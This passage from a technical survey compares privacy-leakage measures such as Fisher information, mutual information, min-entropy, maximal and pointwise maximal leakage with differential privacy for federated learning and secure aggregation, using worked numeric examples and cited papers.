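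*Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) extends this to whole records. It defines the Fisher information loss η so that η² is at least the Fisher information in every direction. Any unbiased estimate of a value in the record then has a standard deviation of at least 1/η. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the model's weights, η is the largest rate at which the weights change with the record, divided by σ.

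Unlike mutual information, this measure needs no prior and gives a separate figure for each record. Hannun and colleagues found low values for typical handwritten digits and high values for unusual ones. In tests on medical and census data, attackers inferred a hidden attribute more often for people with high values. Giving those people's records less weight in training made everyone about equally vulnerable, with little loss of accuracy.

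The restriction to unbiased estimates is serious because attackers who use prior knowledge make biased ones. In the blood pressure example, limiting the leakage to 0.1 bits requires noise with a standard deviation of 52 mmHg, so an unbiased estimate is typically off by at least 52 mmHg. But an attacker who ignores the message and always guesses the population mean is typically off by only 20 mmHg. Combining the message with the mean reduces this error to 18.7 mmHg, which equals the rate-distortion bound.

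There is a version of the Cramér-Rao bound for biased estimates:

mean squared error ≥ (rate at which the average estimate changes with s)² / F(s) + bias².

If an attacker always guesses the mean, the rate of change is zero, so only the bias remains and the Fisher information doesn't matter. Hannun and colleagues argue that bias can reduce the squared error only when the attacker estimates several numbers together, not a single number. This is true if the attacker has to do well for every possible blood pressure, but not if it only has to do well on average over a known population.

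Adding the information in the prior solves this problem. By the van Trees inequality, the average squared error is at least 1/(F + J), where F is now the average Fisher information and J measures how concentrated the prior is. For a Gaussian secret, J is 1/var S, and the result is again 18.7 mmHg. However, the analyst must know the prior, as with mutual information.

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, tested the unbiased limit on a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the predicted squared error per pixel was above 1 for every training image, which they regarded as perfect privacy. Bourne and Allison point out that guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of at most 0.25, so the prediction can't hold for all attackers.

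In another test, Guo and colleagues added very little noise and attacked each image 10,000 times, using knowledge of all the other images. Most reconstruction errors were above the predicted limit, but some were below it, probably because the attack was biased for images that were hard to reconstruct. Ranking the images by Fisher information was more reliable than the limit. The attack recovered the images with the highest Fisher information perfectly and failed on those with the lowest. Because the ranking depends on the private records, Guo and colleagues recommend keeping it secret.

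Newer attacks make more use of prior knowledge. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reconstructs images from noisy gradients using an image generator that has learned what images look like. Its theoretical analysis shows that the attack's error grows with the noise, but this result doesn't set a minimum error for other attacks.

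*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) converts Fisher information into Shannon information, measured in bits, for trained networks split between a user's device and a server. It assumes the strongest attacker's error equals the Cramér-Rao limit, so the result is still unreliable for attackers who know the prior.

### Does high leakage mean that an attack exists?

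Low leakage limits the average success of every attacker. High leakage sometimes guarantees that an attacker with unlimited computing power would succeed, but it doesn't show that anyone can carry out an attack in practice. For a fair yes-or-no secret and a leakage of I bits, the best such attacker is right with probability at least ½ + I/2, because if its guess is wrong with probability q, at least 2q bits of uncertainty remain. In the two-bit example, the server's half bit therefore puts the best success rate between 75% and 89%. The true value is 75%, because the server knows the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise.

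Real attackers have no such guarantee, as the encrypted messages and the failed image searches in earlier sections show. An analyst has to test attacks separately, and a failed attack doesn't reduce the leakage.

Accurate models may unavoidably leak some information about membership. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, considers n pairs of records, with one record from each pair chosen by coin toss for the training data. An observer sees only the difference between the model's errors on the two records. The paper covers a class of linear models, including a form of logistic regression, that have many more features than records and are trained on about as few records as accuracy allows. For every accurate training method in this class, there is a data distribution for which the differences reveal at least a fixed fraction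 of a bit per pair, however large n is. In one simple case, the proven minimum is about 0.0004 bits per pair, which guarantees an unlimited attacker a success rate of only 50.02%.

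## Checking the cases an average hides

A protocol can disclose everything in a few cases and still have low leakage, because mutual information is an average over all pairs of secret and view, weighted by their probability. The view also depends on the other participants' data and on everyone's random choices, so mutual information averages over those too. A rare secret, or a round in which the noise happens to be close to zero, adds little to the average, however much the adversary learns from it.

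Suppose a participant holds a 20-bit secret and all 2²⁰ values are equally likely. A faulty protocol sends the whole secret in 1% of runs and an empty message in the rest, so it leaks 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 bits on average. A milder protocol sends only the first bit of the secret, in 20% of runs. Its average leakage is also 0.2 bits, even though it never reveals more than one bit of anyone's secret and the faulty protocol reveals the entire secret of one participant in 100.

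The limits on guessing from the previous section still hold here. For 0.2 bits, the relative-entropy bound on the success rate is 1.6%, and the true rate for the faulty protocol is 1%. But the bound is also 1.6% for the milder protocol, where the true rate is about one in 870,000.

### Smith's two programs

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that mutual information gives poor security guarantees. His example has two programs that read a secret of 8k bits, with all values equally likely:

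- The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and outputs 1 otherwise.
- The partial program always outputs k + 1 bits of the secret, say the first k + 1.

Neither program uses randomness, so the leakage equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program leaks ⅛ × 8k = k bits from the cases that reveal the secret, plus ⅞ log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.17 bits from the others. The partial program leaks k + 1 bits, so it is worse by mutual information.

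With k = 4, the secret has 32 bits, and the mutual information is 4.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 5 bits for the partial program. An attacker who sees the output can guess the secret 12.5% of the time with the all-or-nothing program, but only one time in 134 million with the partial program.

Mutual information sometimes gives the right ranking. If the first five bits encode a patient's diagnosis and the rest are unimportant, the partial program always reveals the diagnosis, while the all-or-nothing program lets an attacker guess it correctly only 15% of the time. Smith's objection holds when the attacker needs the complete secret, as with a password.

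### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative compares the best guess before and after the attacker sees the view:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(p / p₀).

As in the previous section, p₀ is the attacker's best success rate without the view and p is the best with it. For the faulty protocol, p is about 1% and p₀ is 2⁻²⁰. The view multiplies the attacker's chance by about 10,500, so the min-entropy leakage is 13.4 bits. In the milder protocol, the view multiplies the chance by 1.2, so the leakage is 0.26 bits.

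Papers define this measure in two ways. Smith averages the success rates over all views and then takes the logarithm. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model*, take the logarithm of the success rate for each view and then average the results. Their version gives 0.2 bits for the faulty protocol, so it hides the same disclosures that mutual information does.

Even Smith's version can miss leakage, because it counts only changes to the best guess. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, and a message flags 60% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flagged patient's probability of having the condition rises from 1% to 38%. "No condition" is still the best guess for every patient and is right 99% of the time with or without the message, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

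### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, start from an attacker whose goal the system designer doesn't know. The attacker may want any discrete function U of the secret, including one that involves chance. Maximal leakage is the largest possible improvement in guessing any such U:

maximal leakage = max over U of log₂ (success in guessing U with the view / success without it).

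There are infinitely many functions to check, but Issa and colleagues prove that the result has a simple form when the secret and the view are discrete:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σᵥ maxₛ p(v|s).

For each view, the analyst finds the highest probability that any secret gives it, then adds up these probabilities. In the condition example, the highest probability is 0.60 for a flag and 0.99 for no flag. They add up to 1.59, so the maximal leakage is log₂(1.59), or about 0.67 bits.

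The proof constructs a function that reaches this value. In the example, the function assigns each patient without the condition at random to one of 99 equal groups. The attacker tries to guess whether the patient has the condition and, if not, which group the patient is in. Each of these 100 possibilities has a probability of 1%, so a blind guess is right 1% of the time. An attacker who guesses "condition" after a flag and any one of the groups otherwise is right 1.59% of the time.

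For the faulty protocol, the sum is 2²⁰ × 0.01 + 0.99, and its base-2 logarithm is again 13.4 bits. The two measures agree because all the secrets are equally likely. Braun and co-authors had earlier defined maximal leakage as the highest min-entropy leakage under any prior, and found that equal probabilities are the worst case. The 13.4 bits is therefore the leakage for the worst prior as well as the worst function.

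If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the view multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing any discrete function of the secret by at most 2^ℓ. Issa and colleagues show that the same limit applies to attackers who make several guesses, whose guesses only need to be close, or who decide what to guess after seeing the view.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be many times larger. If a participant sends a fair private bit but flips it 49% of the time, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the flipping probability approaches 50%, so no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage.

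Rare disclosures can still go undetected, because the sum includes all views and a rare view adds little. If the faulty protocol revealed the secret in only one run in a million, its maximal leakage would be about 1 bit. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer accepts a complete disclosure if it is unlikely enough.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, give each view v its own figure:

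ℓ(v) = log₂ maxₛ [p(s|v) / p(s)].

The quantity ℓ is the largest factor by which seeing the message v raises the probability of any secret, expressed in bits. For the faulty protocol, ℓ is 20 bits when the message contains the secret and 0 when it is empty. The average of ℓ is 0.2 bits, which equals the mutual information in this case and is never smaller than it in general. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of 2^ℓ, which is 13.4 bits here.

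| Protocol | Mutual information | Min-entropy and maximal leakage | Pointwise, worst view | Best guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (20-bit secret) | 0.2 bits | 13.4 bits | 20 bits | 1% |
| Milder (20-bit secret) | 0.2 bits | 0.26 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 870,000 |
| All-or-nothing (32-bit secret) | 4.17 bits | 29 bits | 32 bits | 12.5% |
| Partial (32-bit secret) | 5 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits | 1 in 134 million |

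Saeidian and colleagues describe two mechanisms that both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit for a secret with three equally likely values. Every view from the first leaks exactly 1 bit, but one view in six from the second reveals the secret completely. The researchers suggest that an average over views may not be good enough in healthcare, where even an unlikely disclosure can be unacceptable.

A designer can require ℓ(v) to stay within a limit for every view, or for all views except a fraction δ. The faulty protocol meets a limit of 0 bits with δ = 1%. The 1% is explicit in this guarantee, so a hospital can decide whether to accept it.

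### Processing and repeated use

An attacker can't increase min-entropy leakage or maximal leakage by processing the view, because any guess based on the processed view is also a guess based on the original. The two measures behave differently when a protocol runs more than once.

Messages that each have zero min-entropy leakage can still leak information together. Suppose the condition example produces two independent messages about the same patient. Each leaks zero by itself, but two flags raise the probability of the condition from 1% to 97%, which changes the best guess and makes the total leakage greater than zero. Adding up the leakage from individual rounds therefore doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the total.

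With maximal leakage, the sum over rounds is a valid upper bound if the messages are independent of each other once the secret is fixed, for example because each uses fresh noise. The bound can be very loose. Over 100 runs of the faulty protocol with the same 20-bit secret, the sum is 1,336 bits. The actual maximal leakage is 19.3 bits, because the protocol has a 63% probability of disclosing the secret at least once.

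The sum is not a bound if a later message depends on the randomness used in an earlier one. In the earlier example, where one message contains a masked bit and the next contains the mask, each message has a maximal leakage of zero, but together they reveal the bit. The analyst then needs conditional maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues define as the worst case over everything the adversary might already hold. The total leakage is at most the maximal leakage of the first message plus the conditional maximal leakage of the next.

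Pointwise limits add up over rounds, as do the fractions δ of exceptions, provided that each round's limit holds given whatever the earlier rounds revealed. But processing can break a limit that allows exceptions. Saeidian and colleagues describe a secret with four equally likely values and a mechanism with four views. Two of the views, with a combined probability of one in six, each reveal the secret completely, which is 2 bits. The other two leak 0.26 bits each. If each revealing view is merged with one of the others and only the merged result is passed on, both merged views leak 0.42 bits, so a limit of 0.26 bits that held five times in six now never holds.

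The recipient of the merged views knows less than before, so this is a weakness in how the guarantee counts exceptions and not a new attack. Saeidian and colleagues propose a different guarantee that applies the limit to every view with probability at least δ, including any that processing produces, so processing can't break it. In general, neither guarantee implies the other.

### What the measures cost to compute

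To calculate min-entropy leakage, the analyst needs the success rate of the best possible attacker. This may be feasible for a single membership bit, because it requires only the probability of each view with and without the record. A whole dataset has too many possible secrets to compare. The success rate of a real attack gives a lower limit on the best attacker's rate.

Calculating maximal leakage requires the highest probability of each view under any secret. If the view depends only on the secret, without noise or other participants' data, the calculation simplifies to the logarithm of the number of possible views. A participant who rounds a value to one of four levels before sending it therefore leaks at most 2 bits, whatever the distribution of the data.

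Gaussian noise does much worse by this measure. Issa and colleagues show that the maximal leakage is infinite if the secret and the view are jointly Gaussian and not independent. This includes the earlier blood pressure example, where the noise limited the mutual information to 0.1 bits. The maximal leakage becomes finite if the hospital first limits the readings to a fixed range. With a range of 100 mmHg and the same noise, it is at most 0.82 bits.

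*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2023) gives an upper bound on the maximal leakage of a complete training run in which updates have limited length and Gaussian noise is added. The simplest case is a single update that can be any vector of length up to C. If the model has d weights and the noise has standard deviation σ, the maximal leakage is roughly √d · C/σ nats when d is large. Unlike the corresponding bound on mutual information, C²/(2σ²), it grows with the size of the model.

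With secure aggregation, the other participants' data replace the noise, and the analyst would have to estimate the probabilities from simulations. Issa and colleagues prove that this is impossible without a known lower limit on the probability of the rarest secret. A secret that never occurs in the simulation could produce views that no other secret produces, and maximal leakage counts those views in full. Even with such a limit, the number of runs needed grows with the number of possible views divided by the probability of the rarest secret. For a 20-bit secret and 2²⁰ possible views, their formulas give between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ runs, ignoring constant factors. A gradient has far more possible values, so it would require even more runs.

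Calculating pointwise maximal leakage requires the probability of the observed view and a search over all secrets. A participant who calculates it before sending a message, and withholds the message if the figure is too high, can still reveal information by withholding. If a hospital skips a round only when its update would expose a patient with a rare disease, the server can infer from the skipped round that the hospital has such a patient. Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that a designer still needs figures for individual views to set a sensible policy.

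### How the prior changes the result

The measures respond differently when a secret becomes rarer. The table shows the condition example with the same message and two different priors:

| Measure | 50% of patients have the condition | 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.36 bits | 0.028 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.67 bits | 0 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.67 bits | 0.67 bits |
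| Pointwise, worst view | 0.98 bits | 5.2 bits |

When the condition is assumed to be rarer, mutual information falls because there is less uncertainty to remove, but the pointwise figure rises because a flag is much more surprising. Saeidian and colleagues likewise find that, for a bit that its owner sometimes flips, pointwise leakage rises as the prior becomes more skewed. A hospital can therefore lower its reported mutual information by assuming a rarer condition without making its patients any safer.

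Mutual information can hide a large leak about unusual participants because it averages the contributions from each secret, weighted by how common that secret is. Calculating each contribution separately reveals the difference. When 1% of patients have the condition, the contribution is 2.6 bits for a patient who has it and 0.002 bits for one who doesn't. The average is 0.028 bits, which is far below the first figure and well above the second.

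Gaussian data show the same pattern. When noise limits the average leakage to 0.1 bits, a patient with exactly average blood pressure contributes 0.007 bits, and one whose reading is 60 mmHg higher contributes 0.85 bits. In joint training, a children's hospital among general hospitals could also leak more than the average, since its updates may lie far from those of the other hospitals.

**Other participants' data.** Maximal leakage depends on which values of the target's secret are possible, but not on how likely each one is. It does depend on the distribution of the other participants' data, because those data help determine the view. When the server receives the sum of two fair bits, the maximal leakage about one of them is 0.58 bits. If the other bit is 1 only 1% of the time, the sum equals the target bit 99% of the time, and the leakage rises to 0.99 bits. An analyst who reports maximal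 leakage for secure aggregation must therefore justify the assumed distribution of the other participants' data.

An analyst can also make mutual information independent of the target's prior by taking its highest value under any prior, called the Shannon capacity. This doesn't help with rare disclosures. The faulty protocol's capacity is still 0.2 bits, because the protocol sends an empty message 99% of the time whatever the secret is.

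**Side information.** An adversary may already know something about the secret or about whatever hides it. Suppose a hospital adds fresh noise to its update, and the adversary knows something about the hospital's patients but nothing about the noise. Conditional maximal leakage is then no higher than ordinary maximal leakage, so a bound calculated without side information covers all such adversaries. For mutual information this is true only on average, and a particular piece of knowledge can raise the figure, as in the earlier example with 300 other participants.

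Published messages can reveal much more about one person to someone who has side information about the other participants. Su and colleagues study a system that collects one message from each person and publishes the messages in random order. With yes-or-no answers from 1,000 people, the published list gives someone who knows only the overall distribution about 0.0007 bits of information on one person's answer. Someone who knows the other 999 answers can work out the remaining one exactly. Publishing yes-or-no answers in random order reveals the same information as publishing their sum, so the result also applies to secure aggregation.

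Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone point out that the information attackers gather from social networks and forums is often inaccurate or out of date, and they propose a version of min-entropy leakage that accounts for the attacker's beliefs. The measures above assume that the adversary knows the correct probabilities. An adversary who doesn't will usually guess less well than these measures indicate, but a participant can't rely on that.

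### The case for the average

Worst-case figures can greatly overstate the realistic risk. In the blood pressure example, a message two standard deviations above average has a pointwise leakage of 3 bits. That figure comes from a hypothetical reading 111 mmHg above the population mean. The message makes such a reading about eight times as likely, but almost no patient has one, so the attacker gains very little.

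Meeting a worst-case target can also require far more noise. The hospital in the earlier example shortens its update to length C and adds noise with a standard deviation of 8C. This limits the mutual information to at most 0.011 bits, which keeps membership guesses close to even odds. With the same noise, the maximal leakage for the linear model of handwritten digits, which has 7,850 weights, is about 16 bits. Reducing it to one bit would take about 16 times as much noise, a standard deviation of about 128C, and the model would probably learn very little from such updates.

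The 16-bit figure comes from considering an attacker who tries to identify one update among an enormous number of possibilities. If the attacker's chance of success is negligible, multiplying it by 2¹⁶ may still leave it negligible. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the multiplier is irrelevant because the chance of guessing correctly can at most double. Mutual information gives a more useful limit for such questions.

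Designers who adopt a strict worst-case condition may then loosen its parameter. Saeidian and colleagues make this point about local differential privacy, citing a finding that Apple's system had a small ε for each item of data but could reach a total ε of 16 per day. With ε at 16, the formal guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of almost nine million.

Mutual information can also detect leakage that an average error misses. Issa and colleagues discuss a scheme that tosses one coin to decide whether to send a list of bits unchanged or with every bit flipped. If a hospital sent 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses this way, an attacker would expect to get half of them wrong, the same as by blind guessing. But only two lists are possible, so the attacker can find the right one in two tries. Mutual information and maximal leakage are both 999 bits.

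Sreekumar, Cohen and Gündüz (2018), in *Privacy-aware Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, describe mutual information as perhaps the most common measure in information-theoretic studies of privacy. They cite a result that mutual information bounds average leakage under any other privacy measure, up to a constant factor. The result can't apply to maximal leakage, as the flipped-bit example shows, so it justifies using mutual information only when the concern is average leakage.

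The average is most informative when disclosures are similar in size and participants are similar to each other. When they aren't, an analyst can often count the rare cases. For example, if only one participant's records activate a ReLU neuron, the summed gradient exposes that participant's gradient for the neuron. An analyst can simulate training rounds and record how often this happens and which participants it affects. If it happens in none of 1,000 independent simulated rounds, the analyst can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 0.3% of rounds, assuming that the simulated data resemble the real data.

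## Comparing a leakage figure with differential privacy

Differential privacy is the usual worst-case guarantee in machine learning, so readers may want to know how a leakage figure relates to ε. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes differential privacy as a bound on the additional risk of disclosure. Differential privacy always limits the average leakage about a single record, but a low leakage figure is much weaker evidence of differential privacy, and most of the figures in earlier sections do not imply it.

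### From ε to nats

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the records and Y the output, and write X₋ᵢ for all the records except Xᵢ. The conditional mutual information I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) measures what Y reveals about one record to someone who knows all the others. If the protocol satisfies ε-differential privacy, this is at most ε nats:

1. The conditional mutual information is the average of ln [p(y|x₁, …, xₙ) / p(y|x₋ᵢ)].
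2. The denominator averages the probability of y over the possible values of record i. These datasets differ only in that record, so ε-differential privacy guarantees that each gives y at least e^(−ε) times the probability in the numerator.
3. The ratio therefore never exceeds e^ε, and the average of its logarithm never exceeds ε.

The argument holds for every prior, including priors under which the records are correlated.

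For small ε the true limit is much lower, because the logarithm is negative for some outputs. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, lower the bound to ε² nats when ε is below 1. They also give the best possible bound on the relative entropy between the outputs of two neighbouring datasets, which simplifies to ε tanh(ε/2), or about ε²/2 for small ε. This also bounds the leakage. A participant who sends a yes-or-no answer and flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) leaks about a quarter of that:

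| ε | Simple bound | ε tanh(ε/2) | Leakage of the flipped answer (even odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.0012 nats |
| 1 | 1 nat | 0.46 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 8 | 8 nats | 8.0 nats | 0.69 nats |

When there are several rounds, an analyst should convert each round's ε to nats before adding. For 100 rounds with fresh noise and ε = 0.1 each, the leakage bounds add up to 0.5 nats. Adding the ε values first gives ε = 10, which converts to 10 nats.

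Converting ε to nats loses part of the guarantee. When ε = 1 and both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to 73%. Converting ε to 0.46 nats and then applying the relative-entropy bound on guessing raises that limit to 94%.

### Cuff and Yu's theorem

To get a guarantee comparable to differential privacy, Cuff and Yu take the largest value of the conditional mutual information over all records and all priors:

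max over i and all priors of I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε nats.

They prove that this condition lies between ε-differential privacy and the approximate version with parameters ε and δ. The proof above shows that it follows from ε-differential privacy. To show that it implies the approximate version, they use the freedom to choose the prior:

1. Take any two datasets that differ in one record, and consider only priors that give all other datasets probability zero.
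2. The other records are then fixed, so the limit applies to a single yes-or-no question: which of the two datasets is the real one?
3. If the output leaks at most I nats about the answer, the two datasets can't give any set of outputs probabilities that differ by more than √(2I).

The result is approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2I). A leakage of 0.005 nats guarantees only δ = 0.1. Practitioners often want a δ of about 10⁻⁵, which this conversion guarantees only if the leakage is below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

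Cuff and Yu call the two definitions equivalent if either the records or the outputs have finitely many possible values. Equivalent here means that making one guarantee's parameters small enough also makes the other's as small as desired. The conversion depends on the size of the record. A protocol that publishes a record with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise sends nothing, has δ = 10⁻⁵. It leaks at most 0.00001 bits for a yes-or-no record, but can leak 0.25 bits for a small colour photograph stored in 24,576 bits. For a continuous record, the leakage can be infinite.

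The blog post *On "Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint"* (2017) objects to the word "equivalent". It argues that the same reasoning would make an exponential function equivalent to a straight line, because both approach the same value near zero. In its main example, one method adds noise to a count and another publishes each record in full with probability ε. Both satisfy the weaker condition, although the second is plainly unacceptable.

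A simple comparison supports the objection. A count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 leaks at most 0.005 nats about any one record. Publishing each of 1,000 yes-or-no answers with probability 0.7% meets the same bound, but reveals about seven people's answers in full. The theorem is correct as a statement about limits, but no one can derive a useful ε from a leakage of 0.005 nats.

### Why one assumed prior is not enough

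The second half of the proof works only because the limit holds for a prior concentrated on any two neighbouring datasets. Cuff and Yu note that their definition would have been much weaker if they had fixed a particular prior, such as independent records from one distribution. Most leakage figures for joint training are calculated under a particular prior.

For example, if 1% of patients have a condition, the earlier message, which flags 60% of them and 1% of the other patients, leaks 0.02 nats. But a flag is 60 times as likely for a patient who has the condition, so ε is ln 60, or 4.1. If only one patient in a million has the condition, even a message that always reveals it leaks 0.00002 bits, and no finite ε applies.

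Leakage figures for secure aggregation treat the other participants' data as noise, while Cuff and Yu's definition assumes that the adversary knows those data. If every participant uses all its records, such an adversary can subtract the other contributions from the sum and recover the target's exactly. An exact sum therefore can't satisfy differential privacy, however many participants there are. The earlier example with 300 other participants showed a milder version of this problem, in which average leakage was low but the server could easily tell two extreme updates apart.

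In *Privacy Aware Learning*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) had already limited the worst-case leakage over priors in a learning problem. Each person sends the learner only a disguised version Zᵢ of a record Xᵢ, and the leakage I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) must stay below a limit I* for every prior, or for every prior that meets some constraints. Since each message depends on one person's data, the definition doesn't need to condition on anyone else's.

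They then worked out how much this limit reduces accuracy. For problems with d dimensions, n disguised records are worth roughly n·I*/d ordinary ones, or about n·ε²/d under differential privacy with parameter ε. A million disguised 100-dimensional records would thus give about as much accuracy as 100 ordinary ones, either with I* = 0.01 nats or with ε = 0.1. Duchi and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, and that ordinary training on suitably randomised gradients achieves it.

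### One record and the whole dataset

Sreekumar and colleagues cite an example of a differentially private scheme with arbitrarily high mutual information leakage. This is consistent with the bound of ε nats, because the bound applies to leakage about one record given the others, while the example concerns leakage about the whole dataset.

Suppose a registry counts how many of a million patients smoke, where each is equally likely to smoke or not, and publishes the count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 and the count has a standard deviation of about 500, so the published number leaks 5.2 bits about the dataset. It leaks at most 0.007 bits about any one patient, even to someone who knows all the other patients' answers. If each patient instead sent an answer that was sometimes flipped at random, with the same ε, the answers together would leak about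 1,800 bits.

The total over n records can reach nε nats, by the chain rule. Cuff and Yu also discuss a stricter definition, free-lunch privacy, which limits the total to ε nats. That limit would make most releases useless, because a statistic has to reveal something about the dataset to be worth publishing.

The unit of protection matters for the same reason. Record-level differential privacy protects a single record, while a leakage figure in federated learning often refers to a participant's whole update. If a hospital holds 1,000 records, each protected with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for its whole dataset weakens to ε = 100.

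Cuff and Yu's condition doesn't extend to groups in this way. In one of their examples, a protocol compares two records. With a small probability, say 1%, it publishes the record if they match, or the fact that they differ if they don't. Someone who knows one record can learn only whether the other matches it, which is at most 0.01 bits. An outsider who knows only that the records match may learn the entire record. With 20-bit records, this leaks 0.2 bits about the pair, and with continuous records the leakage is infinite. Under ε-differential privacy, the leakage about a pair cannot exceed 2ε nats.

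### Correlated data

With ε = 0, the messages are independent of everyone's data. But Li, Gundersen and colleagues point out that an honest participant's secret and the adversary's view can still be dependent if the participants' data are correlated. As an earlier section showed, the leakage consists of what the corrupt participants could infer from their own data and what the outputs add. If all participants but one are corrupt, differential privacy limits what the outputs add, and ε = 0 makes it zero. The remaining dependence comes from the adversary's own data and is part of the unavoidable leakage.

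Correlation causes a more serious problem when ε is above zero, because the output itself can reveal more than ε nats about a record to an adversary who doesn't already know the other records. In Cuff and Yu's extreme example, all entries in the dataset are equal, and a noisy average can reveal every one.

Suppose a care home has 100 residents and an infection reaches either all of them or none. The home publishes the number of infected residents with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The true number is 0 or 100, so an outsider can infer every resident's condition by checking whether the published number is above 50, and will be right 99.66% of the time. Someone who already knew whether one resident was infected would learn nothing new, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

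Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the guarantee is for. If one resident had refused to take part, the outsider would still have been right 99.65% of the time. Differential privacy therefore works as intended for a person deciding whether to participate. But it doesn't guarantee that the person's condition will stay private, so a care home that has to protect its residents' medical information would need a stronger limit.

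If the records are independent, knowing the others can only increase what the output reveals about the target, so the bound of ε nats also covers adversaries who know less. If the records are correlated, an analyst can't drop the conditioning on the other records. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) gives a bound of ε(e^ε − 1) nats without that conditioning, in a setting where participants' data are correlated. The paper uses it to limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. For a single input whose neighbours resemble it, as in the care home, that bound can fail unless the analyst conditions on the other inputs or on whatever makes them similar.

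An alternative, Pufferfish privacy, includes the assumed correlations in the definition by letting the designer specify which facts are secret and how the data might be distributed. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2023), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, express this guarantee as a limit on the mutual information between the output and the secret, given any public information. The protection depends on whether the designer has listed the right distributions.

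### When other participants' updates are enough

An exact sum of fixed updates can't be differentially private, but training usually involves some randomness because participants draw new batches each round. Elkordy and colleagues left open whether this randomness could be enough for differential privacy. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) shows that it can, but only under conditions that rarely hold in practice.

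The basic requirement is that replacing a record must not give the sum a value it could not have had before. A record that alone activates a ReLU neuron violates this requirement, because it makes entries of the sum non-zero that would otherwise always be zero. More generally, each record's gradient must be a weighted sum of the other gradients available in that round.

Ordinary batches fail this test. A fixed dataset has finitely many possible batches, so it can produce only finitely many sums, and adding a record can produce sums that were impossible before. If a hospital uses 32 of its 1,000 records in each round, a given record is included 3.2% of the time, so no finite ε is possible unless δ is above 3.2%.

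Zhang and colleagues obtain a differential privacy guarantee if participants clip their gradients to a maximum length and multiply each record's gradient by a random Gaussian weight, which makes the sum of the gradients Gaussian. The guarantee's ε depends on how much each participant's gradients vary in the direction where they vary least, added up over the participants. In a favourable case, 100 participants, each with 10,000 records, train a model with only 100 parameters, and their gradients vary equally in all directions. If the noise matches that of sampling batches of 100 records, the formula gives an ε of about 0.01 per round at δ = 10⁻⁵.

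The theorem requires gradients to vary in every direction, which is impossible for a participant with fewer records than the model has weights. For the linear MNIST model, each participant would need at least 7,850 records, and even that wouldn't be enough because the model's gradients vary in at most 7,065 directions.

A second version of the theorem covers gradients that all lie in the same smaller space. To check this condition, someone would have to inspect every participant's individual gradients, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants generally need to add noise, and suggest adding it mainly in the directions where the natural variation is too small.

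### Shuffled messages with local noise

Participants may need much less noise if nobody can tell who sent which message. Su and colleagues also consider the case in which each of n people randomises their message with parameter ε₀ before a trusted shuffler publishes the list. For someone who knows everyone else's input, the published list leaks at most about

(e^(ε₀) − 1)/(2n) nats

about the remaining one. The neglected terms shrink faster than 1/n. The bound holds for all priors, including correlated ones, so it is of the kind that Cuff and Yu require.

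With ε₀ = 1 and 1,000 people, the limit is 0.0009 nats, compared with 0.46 nats for a message whose sender is known. If yes and no are equally likely and each answer is flipped with the corresponding probability of 27%, the actual leakage is about 0.00014 nats. As before, this result also applies to secure aggregation. The limit grows quickly with ε₀, and at ε₀ = 8 it is 1.5 nats, more than a yes-or-no answer can contain.

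Su and colleagues also show that the list leaks at most 2ε₀ nats about which message belongs to a given person, even to an observer who knows every input. The factor of 2 arises because moving one person's message to another position affects two people's messages, changing the probability of each by a factor of at most e^(ε₀).

### Error curves for decentralised training

f-differential privacy describes a mechanism more precisely than a single pair of ε and δ. An adversary tries to decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced the output, and the function f is a curve that gives the lowest false negative rate the adversary can achieve at each false positive rate. For Gaussian noise, one number μ determines the curve, and the two datasets are as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by μ. The leakage about the protected record, given the other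 records, is then at most μ²/2 nats under any prior.

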